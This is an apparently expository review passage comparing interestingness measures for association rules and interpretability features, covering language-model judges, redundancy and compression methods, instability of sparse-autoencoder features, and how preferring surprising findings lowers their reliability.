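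*Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, 2004) compared 39 measures with the judgments of one doctor. The rules predicted the course of hepatitis from series of test results. The doctor labelled each rule as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting. The researchers then mined a second set of rules for him to label. He found 12 rules interesting in the first round and eight in the second. For each measure, the researchers ranked the rules by score, assigned labels in rank order, using each label as many times as the doctor had, and checked how well these labels matched his.

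In the first round, the best measure was recall, which is the confidence of the reverse rule. Jaccard, kappa and collective strength tied for second. In the second round, the best measure was credibility, which had come 34th in the first, and ordinary confidence came 37th out of 39.

The doctor's aims had changed between the two rounds. In the first round, a few rules suggested to him that the level of a liver enzyme may follow a three-year cycle, which went against medical common sense. In the second, a few rules helped him confirm this idea. The rules also differed between rounds, so the study cannot separate the effect of his aims from that of the rules. However, Ohsaki, Abe and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of rule interestingness measures in medical knowledge discovery in databases*, compared 40 measures on meningitis and hepatitis data and also concluded that a measure's performance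 depends on how certain the expert is of a hypothesis.

The medical studies and the work of Carvalho and colleagues both found that some formulas predict an expert's interest to some extent and that none is best everywhere. Kappa did fairly well in both. Its average rank in the table is third, with the least variation between data sets, and it was among the steadier measures in the 2004 hepatitis study.

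The two groups seem to disagree about unusual rules. Attribute surprisingness, which favors rules made of weak predictors, came last in Carvalho and colleagues' study, while peculiarity, which scores how far apart values lie, is the only measure on both the 2004 and 2007 lists of steady performers. The results are compatible if experts like rules with unusual values but not rules made of weak predictors.

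### Supermarket analysts

*Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice* (2016) used records from the 1,884 stores of the French chain Intermarché. It sorted 34 measures into six families by how similarly they ranked 1.65 million rules. Two of the chain's marketing analysts then compared one measure from each family, without knowing which measure was which. They read the first ten rules carefully and skimmed up to a hundred more.

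The analysts cared most about reliability and generally preferred to sort by lift. They liked the rule that men under 35 in the department of Oise buy soft drinks, with 32% confidence, although it covered only 0.08% of soft-drink sales. They found collective strength unusable because its top rules had very low confidence, although it had been one of the steadier measures for the doctor.

The analysts' preference changed when they could hide rules that mixed product categories. They then favoured leverage and Fisher's exact test, which give more weight to how many sales a rule covers. Popular products seem to be the reason. Emmental cheese, for example, is in so many baskets that adding it to a rule about cream desserts is pointless, and rules with such additions clutter the rankings of measures that favour broad rules. The filter removed those rules, so these measures could have suited the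 analysts better even if their taste had not changed.

This study reports the analysts' comments but no correlations, so it can't show how closely any ranking matched their interest. It does suggest that the best measure depends partly on what else is in the list.

### Language models rating mathematics problems

A language model can take into account what a pattern is about, which no formula based on four counts can do. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rate mathematics problems as people do. In the study, 63 people from an online platform each rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from American school contests. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

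The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people did. But there were only 18 problems, and one was a deliberately dull control ("What is 28 + 13?"), which makes high agreement easier to reach.

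The models did worse at matching the whole range of human ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which one set of ratings must move to match another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while the models were between 12.4 (Mistral 7B, a small model) and 21.9 (OpenAI's o3) points from the human ratings. A model that rates everything too high also gets a large distance, so the distance does not measure spread alone.

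A second test shows more directly that the models' answers lack variety. The researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement matter to their interest. For every factor, the contestants' answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts. Mixing the ratings of several models improved the results on the first test. The best mixture was at a distance of about 9.1 from the human ratings, as close as the two halves were to each other.

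The models' ratings of interest were also much more closely tied to difficulty than people's were. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest for the average person, at least 90% for the reasoning models, and at least 80% for most of the other models. Some of the gap may be noise, since each person rated each problem only once. Still, a judge that mostly rates difficulty will do well only when harder problems are also more interesting.

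A judge of findings about networks could make a similar mistake, for example by preferring whatever sounds most abstract. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) have three language models rate claims about how two language models behave differently. Some of the claims come from SAE features. The raters score interest and abstraction separately, each from 1 to 5. Kempf and colleagues regard only the relative scores as informative and accept that human raters might disagree.

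In the mathematics study, when people rated problems that language models had written, the highest correlation between any model's ratings and theirs was 0.34, which was not statistically significant. This is a particular worry for features because language models write most feature labels, so a model that judges features by their labels is doing a similar task. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

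### Surprising rules that hold up

*DiSARM* (Liu and Kashima, 2026) uses a language model to judge surprise, the one step that formulas do badly. The system mines association rules in the usual way and keeps those that pass a significance test on separate data, corrected for multiple testing. GPT-5.1 then rates how hard each rule would have been to anticipate, from 1 to 5, and an algorithm selects ten rules that are surprising and unlike one another.

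A different model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the selected rules. The table gives its average surprise score for each of three shopping datasets and, in brackets, the share of rules that were significant in data the system had not used.

| Rules chosen by | Instacart | Retail | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1.00 (100%) | 1.40 (92%) | 1.06 (98%) |
| A language model reading the baskets | 3.38 (44%) | 4.28 (10%) | 4.04 (2%) |
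| DiSARM | 2.00 (100%) | 2.78 (74%) | 1.64 (84%) |

On the Instacart data, the items in the highest-lift rules occurred together 73 times as often as independence predicts, and Gemini rated all of these rules obvious. GPT-5.1 produced far more surprising rules when it read a sample of baskets and proposed unexpected associations, but most failed the test. Some may have been true but too rare to confirm, since the two smaller data sets left only 1,500 to 2,000 baskets for testing.

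DiSARM's own rules are a fairly modest compromise. On Liu and Kashima's scale for human raters, 2 means that a shared category or use makes the association fairly predictable, and 3 means that the association is moderately surprising. Liu and Kashima acknowledge that their thresholds for support, confidence and significance may remove rare associations that would have been more surprising.

Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores for 170 rules. This is decent support for using a model as the judge, with two reservations. The paper says "we manually score" the rules but doesn't give the number of raters or a figure for how well they agree with one another. The 170 rules also include obvious ones chosen by lift and far-fetched ones proposed by GPT-5.1, which are easy to tell apart. Agreement may be lower among rules that have already passed the significance test, which are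 the ones the system has to choose from.

### Interpretable, interesting and important

The studies so far asked their judges different questions. Carvalho and colleagues asked whether a rule was new, the doctor looked for support for a hypothesis, and Liu and Kashima asked about surprise. People may also call a network feature interesting when they mean that it is easy to label or important to the model's behavior.

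| Judgment | Question | Depends on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Does a short label predict when the feature fires? | The feature and its label | Use the label to predict firings on new text |
| Interesting | Would the finding change what this person believes or does next? | The person | Ask the person, or calculate from beliefs they have stated |
| Important | Does anything that matters depend on the feature? | The model and its use | Change the feature and observe the effect |

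Data miners have long distinguished between similar qualities of a pattern. McGarry cites a standard definition of data mining as the search for patterns that are valid, novel, useful and comprehensible.

A feature can have any one of these qualities without the others. The feature for "the" is easy to label but dull, though it may be important for producing grammatical text. The "trainers" feature described earlier is interpretable, although it comes from an untrained network that does nothing useful. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts interests people whether or not it is important to how the image model works.

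Importance also differs from frequency. Kempf and colleagues compared a language model with a version trained on risky financial advice. One finding was that the retrained model gives unethical or dangerous advice. This finding applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but it was correct every time it applied. A filter for common patterns could easily discard it, although it is probably what a developer would most want to know.

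### How far researchers agree about features

Researchers have measured agreement about interpretability. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the proposed interpretations of 40 SAE features were, and they agreed on 37 about whether the interpretation was good enough. Some agreement happens by chance, and kappa corrects for this when the two things it compares are judges:

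kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers agreed 92.5% of the time. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, given how often each said yes, so kappa was 0.83. Kappa was only 0.58 on the finer question of which type of relation an interpretation described.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied where automated labelling goes wrong. They used 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model, with labels from three language models and three automatic scores for each label. Three experts each spent about two hours with an interactive tool and gave final verdicts by hand on 88, 85 and 106 features. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the rest.

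By this method, 45–51% of the features had labels that fit. Another 43–46% fired on passages with nothing evident in common, which the researchers call noisy activation. The label missed a real pattern in only 5–9% of features. If these figures are right, better labelling models would not help much, because the main problem is in the features.

The percentages are rough, however, because nearly all the labels behind them came from the classifier, which scored well below the experts in a test. One of the researchers and a language model made reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Kim and colleagues compared all the labels with these, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight. The experts' labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's 0.23–0.29. The classifier may do better on the whole dictionary, since the experts had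 mostly seen difficult cases.

A procedure that used only automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy, while the experts and their classifiers correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy features. But the procedure correctly identified more of the well-explained features (84%, against 55–75%).

The experts agreed moderately with one another, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature noisy. Their verdicts also depended partly on the order in which they looked at the evidence. One expert read the tool's summary of the machine-written labels, "missing", before looking at the passages, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels, and reversed two other verdicts in the same way. The other two experts usually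 read the passages first and made no such reversals.

No published study appears to have given several researchers the same features and measured whether they find the same ones interesting. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* comes fairly close. Five doctoral students each spent 30 minutes using a tool to explore the features of a model that sorts news articles, and the suggested questions included "Are there any surprising or unintuitive features?" But each student explored freely, and the study reports their opinions of the tool without comparing the features they picked. The tool's ranking treats a feature as interesting if it is linked to the model's predictions or errors, which is closer to importance than to interestingness.

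Two researchers can agree on the label for a feature that fires on sports statistics and still disagree about whether the feature is worth studying, because they know different things and want different things from the model. A low kappa for interest could therefore arise even if both had read every passage correctly, whereas a low kappa for labels suggests that someone misread the passages or applied a different standard.

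## Redundancy among patterns and among features

A pattern is redundant if other patterns in the same report already imply it. Low novelty is a different fault, because it depends on what the reader knew beforehand. Everyone knows that pregnant patients are female, but that rule isn't redundant if nothing else in the report implies it. Conversely, two findings can both be new to a reader even though the second follows from the first. De Bie's method deals with both faults by updating the background distribution after each pattern. Most other remedies deal only with redundancy and don't need to model the reader's beliefs.

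### One rule in many versions

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 are pregnant, and 60 of the 100 have swollen ankles. Half of the pregnant patients own a dog, which is unrelated to whether their ankles are swollen. Forty of the pregnant patients have high blood pressure, and 36 of those 40 have swollen ankles. Among all patients with high blood pressure, pregnant or not, 30% have swollen ankles.

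| Conditions for "swollen ankles" | Patients who meet them | With swollen ankles | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| pregnant | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| pregnant, female | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| pregnant, dog owner | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| pregnant, female, dog owner | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| pregnant, high blood pressure | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The first four rules have the same confidence and the same lift, so a ranking by either measure would list them together. Each additional irrelevant fact in the records doubles the number of versions, so five such facts turn one rule into 32.

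### Closed itemsets and productive rules

An itemset is closed if adding any other item would reduce the number of records that contain it. To find the closed version of an itemset, an algorithm collects the records that contain it and adds every other item that those records all share. Every record with "pregnant" also has "female", so "pregnant" and "pregnant, female" have the same closed version, and the analyst needs only one of them. Dropping the other loses no information about frequency, because an itemset and its closed version have the same support.

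Restricting a list to closed itemsets removes only exact repetition. "Pregnant, female, dog owner" is also closed, since it covers fewer patients than "pregnant, female". If a clerical error recorded one pregnant patient as "male", "pregnant" and "pregnant, female" would both be closed, and even the exact repetition would return. A list of closed itemsets can also be far too long to read, as with De Bie's 2.8 million sets of words, which were all closed.

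Productive rules remove the dog owners. A rule is productive if its confidence is higher than that of every rule with the same conclusion and only some of its conditions:

improvement(A → C) = confidence(A → C) − highest confidence of B → C, for any B that leaves out part of A

B can also be empty, in which case its confidence is the share of all records that contain C. The rule for pregnant dog owners has an improvement of 0, so it fails. The rule for pregnant patients with high blood pressure has a confidence of 90%, compared with 60% for pregnancy alone and 30% for high blood pressure alone, so its improvement is 0.3 and it passes.

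In real data, an irrelevant condition rarely has an improvement of exactly zero. If 31 of the 50 dog owners had swollen ankles instead of 30, the confidence would be 62% and the rule would pass. The analyst therefore has to test whether the improvement could be due to chance. If dog ownership were irrelevant, 31 or more of the 60 patients with swollen ankles would be dog owners 42% of the time. The corresponding figure for high blood pressure is about 0.00003%.

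This test compares a rule only with shorter versions of itself. Suppose nearly all pregnant patients take folic acid and few others do. The rule "if the patient takes folic acid, then swollen ankles" then largely repeats the pregnancy rule, but both rules are productive because neither is a shorter version of the other.

### Compression and Krimp

Another approach is to score the whole set of patterns at once. By the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best set is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, reviews the many methods that use it. Most of them minimize a sum of two parts:

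total length = length of the list of patterns + length of the data when encoded with those patterns

A redundant pattern makes the list longer without making the data much shorter, so it doesn't pay for itself.

The best-known such method for itemsets is Krimp, which Siebes, Vreeken and van Leeuwen introduced in 2006. Its list of patterns is a code table that gives each itemset a codeword, with shorter codewords for itemsets it uses more often:

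codeword length of X = −log₂(uses of X / uses of all itemsets in the table)

Krimp works as follows:

1. It starts with a table that contains only single items.
2. It takes a list of frequent itemsets and tries them one at a time, the most frequent first.
3. It adds the itemset to the table and re-encodes every record, replacing groups of items with codewords and trying longer itemsets first.
4. It keeps the itemset if the total length has fallen, and discards it otherwise.

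For example, suppose eight baskets contain only bread and butter, and 16 contain only a newspaper. That makes 32 items, so bread and butter take 2 bits each and a newspaper takes 1. Each entry in the table takes the bits for its items plus the bits for its own codeword.

| Code table | Table | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items only | 10 bits | 48 bits | 58 bits |
| With "bread and butter" added | 7.2 bits | 22.0 bits | 29.2 bits |

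Krimp keeps the pair. If all eight baskets also contained jam, it would keep the three-item set and reject "bread and butter", because the pair would have nothing left to encode.

Compression can still select poor patterns. Suppose 80 of 100 baskets contain apples, 80 contain milk, and 64 contain both, exactly as expected if the two were independent. Adding "apples and milk" to the table shortens the total from 164 bits to 130, so Krimp would report the pair even though its lift is 1. One codeword for two common items is shorter than two codewords, whether or not the items are related.

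Krimp can also miss patterns that matter. If a pattern takes 40 bits to list and saves 15 each time it occurs, it has to occur at least three times to be worth including, however important it is to the reader. Since Krimp doesn't account for the reader's beliefs, it would also report "pregnant, female", an association the reader already knows.

The result also depends on how the analyst designs the code. Galbrun notes that this freedom can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". Two schemes each shortened the description of a toy data set of nine records, but one produced groups of items that occur together, while the other divided the table into dense and sparse blocks. The search is also heuristic, because there are too many possible sets of patterns to try them all.

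Data miners used compression to study neural networks before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2019, Fischer and Vreeken developed a method that finds a set of association rules that can reconstruct the data, with corrections for exceptions. In 2021, as Galbrun reports, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken used it to find rules about activation patterns in neural networks. Scoring the rules as a set penalizes a rule that restates another. INSIDE-GNN later addressed redundancy by updating a background distribution.

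### Feature splitting and absorption

SAE training resembles minimising the second part of the MDL sum, the length of the data when encoded with the model. It favours dictionaries that reconstruct the activations accurately with few active features. However, the training objective has no term for the length of the dictionary, so it doesn't penalise near-duplicate features as long as they don't fire together.

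Larger dictionaries often contain several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary.

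*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome variant called feature absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so two features should fire on it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But the SAE can get an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another.

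The researchers found a clear case of absorption in an SAE for Gemma 2. One feature fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

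Splitting and absorption both inflate a count of "features found". In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so only one has to fire. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the counts would be 40 and 400, although both dictionaries would describe the same network.

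The nine combined features compress the data no better than separate colour and shape features. If all combinations are equally common, picking one of nine takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the same as picking a colour and then a shape (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3). The sparsity penalty favours the nine because it counts active features instead of bits, and a combined feature replaces two active features with one. Krimp favours "apples and milk" for a similar reason.

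Absorption also hides the redundancy from methods that detect it by finding features that fire together. The "short" and "starts with S" features should both fire on the word "short", but absorption stops "starts with S" from firing there.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. An added feature that improves the reconstruction contains something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something the smaller SAE already represented.

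A larger dictionary finds new features as well as fragments of old ones. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of those 657 fires on "make sure".

To test whether features can be broken down, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

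However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they may not fully capture the Einstein feature. The evidence against a canonical dictionary is stronger than the evidence that any particular feature is redundant. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

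### Different random seeds

Researchers can also keep the size fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features of two such SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and its decoder direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries about four times as large for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

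With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in each Pythia dictionary appeared in no other. Pooling all nine dictionaries would yield about 103,000 features that appeared in only one run. Many of these "orphans", such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had accurate labels. An accurate label therefore does not guarantee that a feature would appear in a second run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much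 less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

The unstable features' individual directions differed between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs reliably found the other 80 and roughly recovered the plane, but represented it with different directions each time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to produce all the others, so pooling such features from many runs gives a highly redundant collection even if no two of them match.

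Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In an older design that penalizes the total strength of activations, less than 1% of features were unstable, but the SAE reconstructed activations less accurately. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labels still scored well. Reproducibility can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one here, which label scores alone would not do.

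### Good benchmark scores without the same features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) varied the amount of training data instead. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With far less data, reconstruction and several other benchmark scores came close to the reference, and some scores were higher, but the features themselves were much less alike. The table shows how many features matched the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's standard, in two kinds of SAE for Gemma 2.

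| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active features, while ReLU SAEs use an older sparsity penalty. A good benchmark score is weak evidence that another training run would find a particular feature. But Ghosh and colleagues do not report how well two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens match. If the match were only 30–40%, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, 29% would be close to the best one could expect.

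Under a looser standard with no similarity threshold, where the encoder and decoder only have to pick the same partner, 67% of BatchTopK features already matched at 5 million tokens. Such a match is weak evidence that two features have the same meaning. One match in the ReLU SAEs paired a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting. In that pair and another of the three shown, the two features had the same position in their dictionaries, so some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point.

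### When a split is a real distinction

Defenders of large dictionaries can reply that a split may reflect a real, finer distinction. Chanin and colleagues accept this for one of their own examples, where a "starts with L" feature split into one for capitals and one for lower case. Only some tasks need the distinction, and both features are easy to identify. Similarly, a medical textbook can have separate entries for two kinds of diabetes without being redundant.

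Two features can fire on different text and still have similar effects on the model. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a pair from an SAE for Pythia-160M. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, so their Jaccard coefficient was just 0.019. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active, both made the same target word more likely, by similar amounts. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

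The grammatical distinction between "the" and "whose" is real, but the two features had nearly the same effect on the model's output. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The test covered one pair and 18 prompts of a single type, so the features might still have different effects elsewhere. Zhang and Wang also found that about 22% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired in largely separate places, which makes those pairs candidates for the same test. Similar directions were more common among the features that account for most of the activation, and researchers are most likely to study those features.

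The idea behind productive rules suggests a more general test: merge two features into one and check whether the model's next behavior becomes harder to predict. If knowing *which* of the two fired improves the prediction on new text, the split reflects a real distinction in the model. If knowing that either fired is enough, they should count as one finding, even if a linguist would distinguish them.

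Absorption needs a different check, because the "short" feature does carry information of its own. The researcher has to remove the general component, as Chanin and colleagues did, and see which effects remain. Reproducibility across seeds can't settle either question, because the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" in every run, which can make a redundant split perfectly reproducible.

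## Novelty and surprise as sources of error

Each finding in a list without redundancy is new to the reader, but readers usually want findings to be surprising too. Choosing findings because they are surprising can lower the share that are true, even if every finding has passed the same test.

### Novel, surprising, important and true

A finding is novel to a person if it is new to them, and surprising if it also contradicts something they believed. Most novel findings surprise nobody. For example, the feature described earlier for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations was new to nearly everyone but contradicted almost nobody's beliefs. A surprising finding can still be unimportant or false.

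*That's Interesting!* (Davis, 1971) argues that people find a theory interesting when it denies something they assume. Davis examined well-known social theories and found that all of them fitted the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Durkheim, for example, argued that suicide, which seems to be an individual act, reflects a process in society. Davis sorts such theories into twelve types, some of which fit findings about networks. In one type, what seems to be a single thing turns out to consist of several, as when the feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and electricity.

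A theory can be dull in three ways: it can confirm what the audience assumes ("That's obvious!"), have no bearing on it ("That's irrelevant!") or deny all of it ("That's absurd!"). So, unlike information content, interest doesn't keep rising as a claim becomes less probable.

Davis also explains why experts and the public find different things interesting. A field often begins by denying common sense, and once its members take that denial for granted, they become interested in claims that contradict it. The recent evidence that most neurons in one model have a single main role, for example, surprises researchers who learned that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but a newcomer might already have assumed it.

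Davis goes further and claims that a theory's truth has very little to do with its impact. The essay can't establish this, because Davis chose theories that were already widely known. Forgotten theories may have contradicted people's assumptions just as often.

### From surprise to error

Even if Davis is right about what attracts attention, it takes three premises to conclude that the findings researchers report are less reliable:

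1. Researchers prefer to report what surprises them.
2. A surprising claim has a low prior probability, meaning that it was improbable before the evidence came in.
3. If two claims have equally strong evidence, the one with the lower prior is less likely to be true.

It follows that the reported findings are less reliable than dull findings with the same support. The size of the effect depends on the test's power, which is the chance that a true claim passes, and on its false-positive rate, the chance that a false claim passes:

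P(true, given a pass) = power · prior / [power · prior + false-positive rate · (1 − prior)]

Suppose the power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, and researchers test 1,000 dull claims and 1,000 surprising ones.

| | Dull claims (prior 0.5) | Surprising claims (prior 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 500 | 50 |
| True claims that pass | 400 | 40 |
| False claims that pass | 25 | 47.5 |
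| Share of passing claims that are true | 94% | 46% |

If researchers report every claim that passes their tests, 86% of the reported claims are true. Reporting all the surprising ones but only one in five of the unsurprising ones lowers this to 70%, even though the tests are just as strict.

In this example, a true claim is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one. Evidence about network features is often weaker. Label scores, for instance, can be nearly as high for random networks as for trained ones, so a high score is little evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. If a true claim were only twice as likely to pass as a false one, 67% of the dull claims that passed would be true, but only 10% of the surprising ones.

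### Two kinds of surprise

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, so one can dispute only whether the evidence is equal and the priors are right. The second premise is less certain. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* distinguishes surprising theories from plausible theories tested by experiments that people didn't expect to work, and considers the second kind the usual case in psychology. Its deliberately silly example is the theory that the six o'clock news tends to start at about six. Nobody doubts this, so even a brilliant experiment could hardly make it more probable.

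When only the success of the method is surprising, the claim itself may have a high prior probability, and the 46% figure doesn't apply. But the surprise is still a reason for caution, because if people had good reason to think the method wouldn't work, its apparent success may be an artefact of the method.

### Citations and replications

Evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect, because it uses citations as a proxy for interest. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Three projects had between them repeated an experiment from each paper. The papers whose results did not hold up had on average 153 more citations than those whose results did, or about 16 more a year. Even after the projects published the failures, only 12% of new citations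 to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They support this by noting that experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes well, so reviewers could probably have seen the same warning signs. But they acknowledge that their data can't show why journals accepted the papers. They report that the citation gap is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone.

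The evidence that unreliable papers attract more citations is mixed. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, examined 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citation counts did not predict success. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimate that a published failure reduced a paper's citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. A paper can also have many citations without being surprising.

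Evidence about surprise itself is scarcer. Dougherty and Horne had ratings of how surprising the original finding was for 100 of the psychology studies. More surprising findings replicated less often, and the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero. However, a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, slightly favoured no relationship, by 1.58 to 1, so the evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* leaves open whether surprising findings also replicate less often in preclinical cancer research.

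A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, either. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated. In the simple model above, this rate would imply that the average published claim had a prior of only about 0.07. But selective reporting and exaggerated effects could produce the same rate even if the claims were more plausible. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed these replications and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict.

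None of these studies looked at interpretability researchers, so they don't show whether those researchers prefer surprising features or whether their surprising findings fail more often than their less surprising ones. The argument gives a reason to expect both, but testing it would require ratings of surprise for many findings about networks and repeated tests of those findings.

### Stricter checks, wrong priors and valuable surprises

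One could object that researchers check surprising claims more strictly, so the evidence isn't equal. For a claim with a prior of 0.05 to be as reliable as the dull claims in the table, its evidence must be 19 times as strong. At the same power, this requires a false-positive rate of 0.0026 instead of 0.05. One successful replication on new data would nearly suffice, raising the claim's probability from 46% to 93%.

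Researchers may not do this in practice. In a separate analysis of about 300,000 significant test results, Dougherty and Horne found slightly weaker evidence in journals with high impact factors, whose papers get many citations. Among the 100 psychology studies, these journals also had slightly more surprising findings. Stricter checks of surprising findings would produce the opposite pattern, but the differences are small, and comparing journals is only an indirect way to compare surprising papers with dull ones.

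Researchers' priors may also be wrong. If they give a 5% chance to claims that turn out to be true half the time, their surprising findings are as reliable as their unsurprising ones. Social scientists seem to have a reasonable sense of which findings will hold up, since the experts' bets predicted replication even after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy accounted for the studies' statistical power. Interpretability is a younger field, and its researchers have already changed their minds about whether single neurons are worth interpreting, so surprise is probably a weaker sign there that a finding is false.

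The third objection is that surprising findings are worth the risk even though they are less reliable. Suppose that reporting a false finding does as much harm as reporting a dull truth does good. Then a surprising finding from the table has a higher expected value than a dull one if a surprising truth is worth at least 3.1 times as much as a dull truth. That is plausible, because a truth with a prior of 0.05 is worth 4.3 times as much as one with a prior of 0.5 when measured by information content.

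*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models a way of limiting the harm, in which researchers mainly replicate interesting findings, defined as those with citation rates in the top 10%. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, so replicating everything would take a lot of work on findings that few people use. But this policy helps only if readers pay attention to the replications, and the 12% figure suggests that many don't.

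### Choosing the most interesting predictors

*Interestingness First Classifiers* deliberately puts interest before accuracy. Its method, EUREKA, works on tables of data, and its "features" are columns such as humidity or age. A language model compares the columns in pairs and judges which would make the more interesting rule if it could predict the outcome by itself. EUREKA ranks the columns by how many comparisons they win. It then trains a simple classifier on the top column and adds the next ones in order until the classifier beats always guessing the most common outcome.

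In two of six data sets, the top column alone failed to beat that baseline. The two columns were a measure of water vapour, used to predict whether an office was occupied, and tissue density, used to predict whether a breast mass was malignant. With the second column added, both predictions beat the baseline. The paper explains that columns that look uninformative tend to seem more interesting, and many of them really are uninformative.

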